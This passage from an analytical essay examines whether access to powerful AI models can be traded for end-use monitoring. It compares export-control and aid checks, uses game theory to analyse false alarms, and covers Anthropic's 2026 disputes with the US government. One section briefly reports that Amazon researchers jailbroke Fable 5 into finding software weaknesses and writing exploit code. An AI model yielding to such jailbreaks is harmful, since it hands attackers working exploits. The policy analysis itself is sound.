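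On 30 June, the department withdrew the requirement for both models in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, as Fortune (2026) also reported, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier for the jailbreak that it believed had prompted the order. The classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks, but none of these measures checks users' nationality.

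Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, which they used to get Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could reproduce the code. If so, m was close to zero for what the jailbreak revealed, and closing the model to everyone prevented very little harm of that kind. Anthropic had an interest in this result, though American government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong.

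The government had reasons besides the jailbreak. Nolan's *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (2026) lists concerns about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons, and an article on Rep. Liccardo's office website mentions officials' worries about a South Korean telecommunications company that had access to Mythos. Such worries are reasonable, given Anthropic's reports that Chinese companies used thousands of false accounts. Tests of a single jailbreak can't show how much a foreign intelligence service would gain from the whole model. But the order shut out all users, although these concerns were about particular ones.

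Honest customers had no quick way to object. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to overturn the order. Its case raised the question of whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised since 2009 that remote use of cloud software does not, as long as the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. Harvard Law Review considers this reading strained, because export rules don't treat the possibility of laborious copying as a release of the technology.

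Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A review might have revealed the practical problem beforehand, since Anthropic could have told the government that it didn't know its users' nationalities.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. That would make a similar order easier to obey, but it would mean asking honest users for another sensitive document. A foreign agent who borrowed an American colleague's login would still pass the check.

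## What do older systems of end-use checks show?

Providers began making access to their strongest models depend on monitoring only months ago, so nobody knows how customers will respond in the long run. Governments and aid agencies have tied supply to checks on use for decades. Three examples are American arms exports, American exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, and food aid to North Korea. In each case, the recipient or its government could obstruct the checks.

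### Weapons sold by companies

An American company needs a State Department licence to export weapons. A regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *End-use monitoring* makes everything exported under the licence subject to a monitoring programme called Blue Lantern. Officials can check a foreign buyer before they grant the licence, before the goods leave or after they arrive. They try to establish that the buyer exists, that it ordered the goods, and that it is using and storing them as agreed.

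The checks cover very few buyers. The department compares licence applications with its watch list of about 295,000 names. In fiscal year 2025, it reviewed 173,514 matches and began just over 390 checks, or about one for every 445 matches. These figures come from the department's annual report, as summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

Officials closed more than 350 cases that year and judged 27% of them unfavourable. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find More Problems* puts the share at 30% in 2021, and the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* puts it at more than a third in 2024. The table gives the main reasons for unfavourable judgements in the two most recent years.

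| Reason for an unfavourable result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign party refused to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Officials had damaging information about it or considered it unreliable | 27 | 29 |
| Officials could not confirm the order or its receipt | 10 | 20 |
| The goods had no secure storage | 11 | 5 |
| Officials could not confirm that the party existed | 1 | 9 |

The reasons for 2025 add up to 118, but 27% of 350 is only about 95, so some cases presumably had more than one reason. Refusals rose by more than two-thirds while the unfavourable share fell, so the increase can't be seen from the overall share alone.

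A check can end unfavourably without anyone having diverted the goods. In 2022, officials closed 226 checks and judged 67 unfavourable. Most of the 67 involved inconsistent paperwork or a party that didn't answer. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report* lists three transfers to another party without permission among them, but no documented diversion.

The share of checks with unfavourable results is also a poor guide to exports in general, because officials don't choose whom to check at random. According to National Law Review's *Blue Lantern Report*, they concentrate on unfamiliar companies, sensitive technology and odd shipping routes. An AI provider that audited only flagged customers would likewise struggle to estimate diversion among the rest.

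After an unfavourable check, the department can deny the licence, remove the party from it, add the party to the watch list or refer the case for enforcement. A buyer that refuses to cooperate can therefore lose the sale even if officials have no evidence of misuse. Denying a licence works best before shipment, because denying the next one doesn't recover weapons already delivered.

### Weapons supplied by the government

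The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme monitors weapons that the American government itself supplies to other governments. It has two levels of checks. Routine checks can be quite casual. Embassy officials must make at least one each quarter, and they usually do so while visiting a base for another reason. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, describes an official who noticed vehicle markings suggesting that the recipient government had passed the vehicles to an unapproved unit.

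Enhanced checks cover sensitive equipment such as Javelin and Stinger missiles and night-vision devices. Inspectors assess the security of the storage site and count the items by serial number every year. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken.

These checks can show that a missile is missing, but they reveal much less about how a partner uses the weapons it still has. GAO found in 2022 that the Golden Sentry programme was not designed to identify use for unauthorised purposes. It recommended that the Defense Department evaluate whether the programme gave reasonable assurance against such use, but officials were still arranging a study two years later.

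#### What happened in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the enhanced checks very difficult. The rules required each sensitive item to be counted within 90 days of its arrival. By 2 June 2023, the United States and its partners had given Ukraine about $1.699 billion worth of this equipment, and the counts were overdue on $1.005 billion of it, or 59%. These figures come from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (January 2024).

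Besides the fighting, the Inspector General blamed a shortage of staff at the logistics hubs, the department's lack of a procedure for monitoring in a war zone until December 2022, and poor checking of the data that went into its inventory database. The evaluation did not examine whether anyone had diverted the weapons. The 59% therefore measures missed counts, not the share of weapons stolen or sold.

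The overdue share fell sharply within a year. By 31 May 2024, it was 12% of items, worth $200 million, even though the total value of the equipment had grown to $2.61 billion. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) attributes much of the improvement to Ukraine's own quarterly reports, which the new procedure allowed in place of American inspections.

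Part of the fall came from closing old entries. When Ukraine reported that it had fired, lost or damaged an item, American staff marked the item inactive and took it off the overdue list. The Inspector General concluded that many of the items nobody had ever counted were probably used up or destroyed in 2022 or 2023. That is plausible for missiles in a war, but the records don't show whether soldiers fired those missiles or somebody sold them.

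Self-reporting also produced errors. Ukraine listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used, then found them during a later count. American staff noticed because they compared each report with earlier ones and with their own database of serial numbers. The comparison also turned up equipment in Ukraine that was missing from the American database.

Equipment that reached Ukraine through another country was harder to track. Of the items that allies passed on, 30% had no inventory data in the American system. The State Department approved these transfers but had no agreement with the Defense Department on notifying the offices that had to inventory the equipment. A cloud platform and a provider could similarly lose track of a customer when the platform holds the customer's requests and the provider holds its application.

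Active fighting also hindered the tracking of American weapons sent to Israel. Between October 2023 and April 2024, American officials could not track 42 deliveries of more than four million munitions because Israeli forces had already deployed much of the equipment. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reports this from a later Inspector General audit, which found that the responsible American offices had not conducted adequate oversight.

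#### What happened after suspected breaches

On paper, a partner that substantially violates its agreement becomes ineligible for more American weapons until the President decides that the violation has ended and accepts assurances that it won't recur.

In practice, the government seldom gets that far. In February 2025, the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations, most of them reported since 2019. The State Department, which is supposed to investigate them, had reported three violations to Congress in that time. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 had reached the State Department more than three years earlier. In one, somebody had allegedly transferred an American military vehicle to a terrorist organisation. The official responsible for the case could not remember it when GAO asked him five years later.

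GAO also looked at 12 incidents in detail. While these were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 partners involved. Some of the incidents may have been minor, and one turned out not to be a violation. But an investigation can't do much to deter a buyer if new sales go ahead before it ends.

The people who check have reasons to be lenient. A defence official told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices, because a report could disrupt relations with the partner. The same staff manage the arms transfers and deal with the partner's officers every week. Violations do sometimes lead to penalties, though. After one unauthorised transfer, the State Department paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars intended for it.

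### Technology with civilian and military uses

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips, lasers and machine tools. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends officials to check whether foreign buyers are genuine and still have what they bought. To pass, a buyer has to be at the address on the export papers and either produce the goods or show convincingly what happened to them.

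In some countries, BIS can't inspect a company until the host government schedules the visit. For years, a government could protect a company from inspection by never setting a date. In October 2022, BIS set a timetable for responding to such delays.

#### The two 60-day periods

If a host government prevents an end-use check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS begins adding the company to its Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS begins moving the company to the much harsher Entity List. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List* describes both steps. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60 days began the day BIS announced the policy, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

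| | Unverified List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on exports | Exporters lose the use of licence exceptions, and need a signed statement from the buyer if no licence is required | Exporters need a licence for the goods specified in the company's entry |
| Usual ground | BIS could not complete a check | The company acts against American interests, or is at significant risk of doing so |
| Who decides on removal | A senior BIS official, once the company shows that it is genuine | Several government departments, by unanimous vote |

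As the last row shows, a company can leave the Unverified List by passing the check it missed, but after the second deadline it can regain access only if every department on the committee agrees. The company and its government therefore have good reason to act before that deadline.

The policy can punish a company for something it didn't do. In its formal rule, *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts that a company may pose a risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control". Matthew Axelrod, the bureau's enforcement chief, justified the policy as a way "to prevent the risk of diversion of any U.S. technology" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31 Including YMTC to Unverified List*, 2022). The policy is harsh on an honest company, but the government that can end the delay also has an interest in the company's success.

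#### China allowed checks and Russia did not

On the day it announced the policy, BIS added 31 Chinese companies, universities and institutes to the Unverified List. It also removed nine Chinese organisations, including Wuxi Biologics, after verifying that they were legitimate. In December, within the second 60-day period or shortly after it, BIS removed another 27 organisations, most of them Chinese, that had passed checks. It removed a further 27 Chinese organisations in August 2023.

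Of the three systems, this is the clearest case of a supplier restoring access in return for monitoring. The deadline probably helped, because China had been slow to schedule checks before it and allowed many of them soon afterwards. But the United States also introduced sweeping controls on chip exports to China on the same day in October, which gave Beijing a broader reason to protect its remaining trade.

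The removals show that BIS completed checks and was satisfied with the results. They are weaker evidence about companies whose checks Beijing had not yet scheduled, because a government that schedules the checks can put the companies most likely to pass first. The buyer also knows in advance when inspectors are coming.

Russia, by contrast, would not cooperate, so BIS moved nine Russian organisations from the Unverified List to the Entity List. These were the first such listings under the new rule, according to LexBlog. By then, American sanctions over Ukraine had cut off most of the technology Russia might have wanted to keep, so the threat to withhold more gave it little reason to cooperate. Similarly, the threat of losing access to an AI model has little effect on a customer who doesn't expect to need it again.

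The removals in August 2023 suggest that China's cooperation continued for at least ten months. Later figures are harder to interpret because they don't separate China from other countries. Kurland (2024), testifying to a Senate committee for BIS, reported more than 1,500 checks in over 60 countries in 2023, and BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries for fiscal year 2025. That total could have risen even if Chinese officials had gone back to delaying visits.

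#### Looking behind the reseller

Only 54 of the 1,840 checks, about 3%, took place before shipment. Checks made after shipment tend to focus on the buyer named in the export papers, who may not end up with the goods.

In March 2026, prosecutors accused three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The case had not been decided when the annual report described it as the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. If the accusation is true, a front company's promise that it was the real customer did nothing to keep the servers out of China.

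The bureau had already published guidance in May 2025 on preventing the diversion of advanced chips. Under it, sellers should treat some facts about a buyer as warning signs, whatever the buyer promises. One is that a data centre's operator can't show it has enough power and cooling to run the chips it has ordered. A large electricity supply would be harder for a reseller to fake than a signed statement about its customers.

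An AI provider could use the same idea. When a reseller claims to serve 50 small security firms, the provider could ask to speak to a few of them, or compare the traffic with what 50 small firms would normally produce. These checks would be much weaker than the one for chips, because a fake software customer doesn't need a building.

### Food aid to North Korea

The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food agency, began sending emergency food to North Korea in 1995, during a famine. Its rule was "no access, no food", so it would not supply a county that its staff couldn't visit. The government kept some counties closed, and the people there received nothing from the agency.

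Even in counties they could enter, monitors couldn't see much of what happened to the food. They usually had to request a visit about a week ahead, and officials went with them. A monitor might see a well-stocked nursery without learning what its storeroom had held the week before. For years the government refused to admit foreign monitors who spoke Korean, so the agency relied on interpreters the government supplied. The agency also never received a complete list of the schools, nurseries and hospitals that were supposed to get the food.

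Nobody could measure diversion directly under these conditions. In *Famine in North Korea* (2007), the political scientist Stephan Haggard and the economist Marcus Noland judged that perhaps 30% or more of the aid failed to reach the people it was meant for. They relied on indirect evidence, such as interviews with refugees and reports of donated grain on sale in markets. They also noted that market prices were far above official ones, which gave anyone who controlled the grain a strong reason to sell it.

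Critics thought the evidence too thin for such a figure. Hazel Smith, a scholar who had worked in the country for United Nations agencies, doubted that the army was taking aid on a large scale. Soldiers and officials had first claim on the domestic harvest, including the rice they preferred, so they had less need of donated wheat and maize. WFP sacks in markets were weak evidence that aid had been diverted, because people reuse sacks. Many refugees came from the poor north-east, so what they had seen may not have been typical.

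The two sides were partly arguing about different harms. Grain that an official stole and sold still fed somebody, and by adding to the supply it probably lowered prices for people who bought food in markets. Haggard and Noland recognised this, but they were also concerned that as aid arrived, the government bought less food abroad and could spend the money on other things. Inspecting storerooms could not reveal this loss, because the aid could help to pay for something donors opposed even if every sack reached a hungry child.

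A similar substitution can happen with AI access. The security firm could use the model only for its approved tests, then move the human testers it no longer needs onto work the provider would never allow. The provider could read every request to the model and still not detect this.

#### Why donors continued or stopped

Donors kept sending food mainly because stopping would have hurt hungry people who had no say in the restrictions. Some donors also wanted to keep North Korea in diplomatic talks. The agency could refuse food to a county closed to monitors, but ending the whole programme over restricted visits would have been much harder to defend.

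North Korea ended the arrangement first, asking the agency in 2005 to wind up its emergency work by the end of the year. The harvest had improved, and South Korea and China were sending large amounts of food with far fewer conditions, which made the agency's checks easier to refuse. The agency returned in 2006 with a smaller programme.

In 2008, the United States promised North Korea 500,000 tonnes of food on better terms, including monitors who spoke Korean. The two governments soon disagreed over those monitors, and in March 2009 North Korea told the American charities involved to leave, after about a third of the food had been delivered. Another American offer collapsed in 2012 after North Korea launched a rocket, so even an agreed system of checks could fail for reasons unrelated to food.

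### How a hosted model differs

Hosted AI access differs from all three systems in what the supplier can observe and what it can take back.

| | Weapons and technology | Food aid | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier can examine | Items and papers at a site, usually on an arranged visit | Stores and recipients, on an arranged visit | Requests and answers, where it keeps or receives them |
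| What stays hidden | Use between visits, and later buyers | Sales after delivery, and money the aid frees | Consent, and what people do with the answers |
| What it can stop | The next shipment | The next shipment | The next request |
| What the recipient keeps | The goods, until they wear out or are used | The food, until somebody eats it | The answers, and any number of copies |

An AI provider can act much faster than the agencies that run end-use checks, and it can keep records much more easily. It can refuse the next request within seconds, while a missile shipment may take months to arrange or cancel. Its logs can cover every request automatically, whereas 390 Blue Lantern checks needed people to investigate each buyer. It can also examine a request before answering, while only 3% of BIS's checks in 2025 took place before export.

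Acting quickly also means that mistakes take effect sooner. The American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's two models shut out honest customers immediately, while the export policy gives a blocked company two 60-day periods to fix the problem.

Inventories are the part of arms monitoring that carries over least well to AI models, because a model's output can be copied. If an inspector finds a Javelin missile with the right serial number in its container, with the seal unbroken, nobody has fired or sold it. But the security firm could show the provider an attack program in its own storage and still have sold a copy the day before. The hashes described earlier can protect the firm's log of what the model wrote, but they don't show how many copies exist.

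### What providers could borrow

The most useful idea is a fixed consequence for blocking a check. Suppose the provider asks the security firm for a flagged conversation that only the firm can read. If the terms don't specify what happens when the firm refuses, someone has to decide whether to risk losing a paying customer over it. Under a published timetable, the provider could move the firm to a weaker model after one deadline and end its access after a later one.

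The deadlines would have to be much shorter than the export policy's. Anthropic's rules require records of the use of its most capable models to be kept for only 30 days, so a firm with 60 days to respond could let the evidence expire. A request should also require the customer to preserve the conversation while the two sides dispute it.

The process for leaving the Unverified List is also worth copying, because a customer that expects to stay banned whatever it does has no reason to cooperate. Companies could get off the list by passing the check they had missed, and dozens did. Similarly, if the firm produces the conversation and its client's contract, the provider should be able to restore the firm's access within days.

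BIS's practice of penalising companies for their governments' conduct makes sense for AI access only when the customer can persuade the party blocking the check, such as a cloud platform that won't pass on an alert. But a small firm has little influence over Amazon and none over a foreign privacy law. In those cases the provider would do better to offer a check that the customer can accept.

Ukraine's experience suggests that customer-held monitoring can work, at least when the customer wants it to. Ukraine's own reports reduced the backlog more than American inspectors could have in a war zone. The reports were useful because the Americans could check them against their own list of what they had sent. A provider could use the count of requests and the hashes in the same way. But a match would show only that the customer's records were complete, and the owner who sells attacks could keep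 complete records.

Intermediaries need as much attention here as they did in Ukraine, where nearly a third of the items that came through allies had no data. A provider could stop a reseller from giving a customer access to a restricted model until both companies had recorded who the customer was and which company would monitor the customer. This rule is easier to enforce with software than with missiles, because the provider can make the reseller's system reject any request without an approved customer's identifier.

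AI providers are likely to face the same financial temptation as arms suppliers. A provider that suspects its largest customer of misuse may prefer to keep investigating while the contract is renewed, as the United States did with $46 billion in new arms sales. To guard against this, it could give the decision to people who don't manage the account, and require them to finish the investigation before the customer gets a stronger model. They should record a finding each time, because in 43 of the 105 closed arms cases, the Defense Department's tracker had no information about the State Department's conclusions.

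## Can an exchange of access for monitoring last?

The security firm lets a provider see some of its work and agrees not to use the model in certain ways. In return, the provider promises to give the firm access, keep its data confidential and penalise it only for good reason. Each side keeps its word only as long as the other does, but neither can fully see whether the other is doing so.

### What the customer can't see

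A firm can't easily check who reads the requests its provider stores. Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a conversation, but the firm has to trust Anthropic's account of what the log contains. Anthropic also promises to notify customers of security breaches in line with their contracts, but it can only report breaches it notices.

The firm may also have trouble finding out why it lost access. The provider may have caught an employee attacking a stranger's network, acted on a false positive, changed its policy or decided to sell a competing service. These could all look the same to the firm, especially under terms like OpenAI's that let the provider act at its sole discretion.

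Customer-held monitoring lets the customer see more and the provider see less. Under the design that OpenAI previewed in August, customers can investigate alerts and enforcement decisions in their own systems. A customer could read the conversation that led to a suspension but still couldn't see why the provider considered that alert serious enough to act on.

### Two kinds of reciprocity

In *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986), the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished two kinds of reciprocity. Under specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of roughly equal value in a set order. Under diffuse reciprocity, the partners may be a group, nobody keeps an exact account, and people do their part because they expect others to follow the same general standards.

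The terms for exchanging access for monitoring are mostly specific. The provider opens a named account, and the customer accepts listed duties. One industry body quoted by Anthropic had eight of its members help settle who holds the data, who holds the encryption keys, what automated review can access and when a person may look. Rules like these make a breach easier to recognise.

Contract terms can't cover everything. Suppose a security firm has answered every question promptly for three years, and then an odd alert appears on a Friday night. The firm would like the provider to call before suspending its account, even if the contract doesn't require it. That expectation is closer to diffuse reciprocity, and it depends on a history that a new customer doesn't have.

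Keohane warned that specific reciprocity can turn into a feud when each side answers the other's last move, and that diffuse reciprocity leaves generous partners open to exploitation. For example, a dishonest owner could behave well for three years to earn the provider's trust, then use that trust to explain away an attack.

### How one false alarm becomes a feud

Game theorists study feuds with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. With the standard payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

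Suppose the provider and the firm both play tit-for-tat, copying each other's last move, and each round lasts a month. In January both cooperate, but a false alarm convinces the provider that the firm has defected. In February the provider restricts the account while the firm still cooperates. In March the provider restores access, but the firm retaliates for February by withholding records. In April the provider restricts the account again while the firm goes back to sharing records, and the two keep alternating in this way.

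During this feud, each side averages 2.5 a month instead of 3. A second mistake may end it or leave both sides defecting. If each side occasionally misreads the other, the long-run average is only 2.25, even when mistakes are rare. Rarer mistakes mean that feuds start less often but last longer.

Generous tit-for-tat solves much of this problem by forgiving some apparent defections at random. Let q be the chance of forgiveness. A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 at first (5 instead of 3). In the next round, the other player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the defector 3. The defection doesn't pay if:

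2 ≤ 3(1 − q), or q ≤ 1/3

So the players can forgive up to a third of apparent defections without making defection profitable. If each side misreads 1% of the other's moves, two players who forgive at this rate cooperate about 98% of the time and average a payoff of 2.98 per round.

The limit of one third applies when both sides have the same payoffs and care as much about next month as about this one, and when no single defection does lasting damage. With the discount factor used earlier (δ = 0.9), the limit falls to about 26%. Because a single attack on a hospital can do lasting damage, a provider shouldn't overlook a third of apparent ones. For minor breaches, however, it could first ask for an explanation instead of restricting access, and offer customers a way to regain any access they lose, like the process that let companies leave the American Unverified List.

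### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Edward Green and Robert Porter explained in a 1984 paper how companies in a cartel might punish each other even though all of them have kept their agreement. In their model, the companies agree to limit production to keep the price high. Each sees the market price but not how much the others produce. If the price drops, a company may have cheated, or customers may have wanted less. The companies respond to a large enough drop by competing normally for a fixed time, then return to the agreement.

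The companies carry out the punishment even though they know that nobody had a reason to cheat. If they excused every drop in price, cheating would become profitable. The result assumes that all the companies see the same price and know what level triggers the punishment, that demand varies independently from one period to the next, and that the companies value future profits enough.

A provider faces a similar problem with false alarms. In the deterrence example, an honest customer has a 2% chance of wrongly losing access every three months (f = 0.02), which adds up to a 33% chance over five years. The provider can't excuse every alert that might be false, but it can make the penalty temporary, as Green and Porter's companies do.

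The next table uses the earlier values for one workspace chosen blindly (p = 0.39, δ = 0.9 and w = 1). It assumes that a suspended customer gets nothing until its access returns.

| Penalty after an alert | Value of access to an honest customer | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Three months' suspension | 9.8 | 0.3 |
| One year | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| Three years | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| Permanent revocation | 8.5 | 2.8 |

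If the likely gain from diversion is worth about one period of access, a year's suspension is enough to deter it, and access is worth 11% more to honest customers than it would be under permanent revocation. Even a year would ruin some small firms, so a review should still come before any suspension. But a published rule would let the provider suspend a firm without accusing it of anything.

### Signals that only one side sees

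The companies in Green and Porter's model all react to the same price. Cooperation is harder when each side sees evidence the other doesn't see. Suppose only the provider sees an alert. If the provider believes the threat of revocation keeps customers honest, it will think the alert is probably false, and acting on it would mean losing a paying customer. The provider therefore has a reason to ignore the alert, and once customers expect that, the threat no longer keeps them honest.

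The customer has a similar problem. If it suspects that somebody at the provider has leaked a client's records, leaving would be an expensive response to what may be a coincidence. The provider also wouldn't know that the customer had left to punish it for a leak.

OpenAI's design removes part of this difficulty, because the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The two could still disagree about what the alert meant, since only the customer has the text. A shared auditor could examine the conversation and the client's contract, then tell both sides whether the firm had permission. The auditor could also inspect the provider's access logs and a sample of its revocations.

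*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent experts secure access to an AI company's confidential information so they can check its claims about safety and security. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues don't consider the top two levels feasible yet.

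The proposal covers developers but not their customers, so auditing the exchange would require access to both. An auditor paid by the provider may also hesitate to find that the provider revoked access unfairly. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms to stop companies from choosing an auditor they expect to be lenient, a body to oversee auditors, and research into other ways of paying them. If the security firm split the cost with the provider, the auditor might be more neutral, but a firm of six may not be able to afford half.

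### When it helps to review less often

Frequent reviews catch a diversion sooner, but they also give the provider more chances to punish an honest customer. Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in 1991 that partners can sometimes cooperate better if they receive evidence in batches.

Suppose alerts appear in 30% of months when the firm is honest and 60% of months when it diverts access, and a month of diversion is worth 0.2 months of access to the firm. If the provider reviews every month and punishes every alert, diversion raises the chance of punishment by 0.3. A penalty worth about 0.67 months of access (0.2/0.3) is then enough to deter it. An honest firm would still lose, on average, 0.2 months of access every month to false alarms (0.3 × 0.67).

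Suppose instead that the provider reviews once a quarter and punishes only if all three months had an alert. An honest firm has a 2.7% chance of punishment (0.3³), and diverting in one month doubles that to 5.4%. To deter diversion, the penalty has to rise to 7.4 months of access (0.2/0.027), but the honest firm's expected loss from false alarms falls by two-thirds, from 0.2 months of access per month to 0.2 per quarter.

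This works only if a penalty eleven times larger is possible and both sides care about the future. The firm also must not learn of the alerts before the quarter ends. If it learned that January was clear, it would know that it couldn't be punished that quarter and could safely divert in February and March.

Customer-held monitoring conflicts with that last requirement. Anthropic sends signals directly to customers so that they can investigate, and a firm whose key has been stolen needs to know at once. A provider could send urgent alerts immediately and hold back the scores it uses to judge the firm's long-term conduct, but it would lose some of the openness that makes the exchange seem fair.

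### A customer that can go elsewhere

The earlier deterrence condition assumed that a customer gets nothing after losing access. In practice it has an outside option, which is whatever it can obtain from another provider or a downloadable model. Let o be the value of that option in each period. What the customer stands to lose is then only w − o, so the condition becomes:

g ≤ δ(p − f)(w − o) / (1 − δ(1 − f))

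With p = 0.39 and no alternative, revocation deters gains of up to 2.8. If a rival's model is worth 80% as much to the customer (o = 0.8), the limit falls to 0.56, even though the monitor is just as good.

The outside option also affects whether customers accept monitoring. Suppose a provider's monitoring reduces an honest bank's payoff by c in each period, through extra contracts, audits and risk. The bank will accept monitoring only if w − c is greater than o. At o = 0.8, it will accept a loss of 0.1 but leave if the loss is 0.25.

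| What customers can get elsewhere (c = 0.1 wherever providers monitor) | Net value at risk per period | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's model worth 0.8, with no monitoring burden | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| The same model, with the same monitoring burden | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Only a downloadable model worth 0.5, because providers honour each other's revocations | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Nothing | 0.9 | 2.5 |

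The first row resembles Anthropic's position after June 2026, when it required retention for its strongest models and OpenAI did not. The table's numbers are invented, but they illustrate a risk to Anthropic beyond lost revenue. When customers have an easy alternative, the threat of revocation is also weaker for those who stay.

However, competition didn't simply remove monitoring, as both companies moved towards designs in which customers hold the data. Anthropic also tried to keep the burden on customers low. It doesn't charge for its safeguards, and they don't change the model's price or usage limits, but customers who store the data pay their cloud company to do so.

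Large customers strongly influenced this result. Anthropic's discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. A six-person security firm benefits from the design concessions these customers won, but it could not have won them by threatening to leave.

#### Would common standards help?

If all providers had to monitor to the same standard, a bank could no longer escape the burden by switching providers. This change (from the first row of the table to the second) would double the largest gain deterred, to 0.56. That is still low, because a customer banned by one provider could get a similar model from another.

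Providers could go further and honour each other's revocations. In the example, this would raise the limit to 1.1, but it would also make mistakes more harmful. An honest firm wrongly banned by one provider would lose the equivalent of 3.4 periods of access instead of 1.7. Shared bans would therefore need an independent appeal, and probably an expiry date.

A voluntary standard would create another version of Green and Porter's problem, this time among the providers. Each could gain customers by quietly offering easier terms, and since many contracts are private, the others might see only that they were losing business. A legal standard could come with inspections and penalties. It might also reduce the competition-law risk rivals could face if they agreed on terms themselves. But it wouldn't reach someone who downloads a model and runs it at home, and providers in other countries might ignore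 it.

A standard can also settle a question too early. If American law in June had required providers to retain data for 30 days, Anthropic would have had less reason to worry about its competitors, but banks might never have got storage under their own control. A safer rule would specify what the monitoring must achieve, such as detecting patterns across a month of traffic, and let companies compete over how to protect the data.

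### A customer stronger than its provider

The US Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, had far more power over Anthropic than an ordinary customer has. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the background to their dispute. Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The software gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

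The limits on use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the department did with Claude. By January 2026, the contract allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not those two.

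#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), two days after meeting Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no person involved, though he thought weapons that do this might eventually prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable.

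He argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The American government can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. A powerful model could combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, so a promise to use the model lawfully would not rule this out.

#### The department's case

According to WFMD, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

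The department objected to letting a supplier decide how it could use a model. At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but told the company that the department had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. In April, the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, also argued in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company". This principle is reasonable because voters can remove a President but not the head of a software company. The department also feared that a model might cost lives by refusing to help during an operation.

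Even if the department wanted neither use, written limits would invite arguments about borderline cases, and it didn't want a supplier judging them. Anthropic couldn't monitor compliance with the terms it was defending. The terms could still matter if an insider or a court case revealed a breach, but they were a very weak form of end-use monitoring.

#### The penalty ran the other way

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Otherwise, the department would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. In his statement, Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

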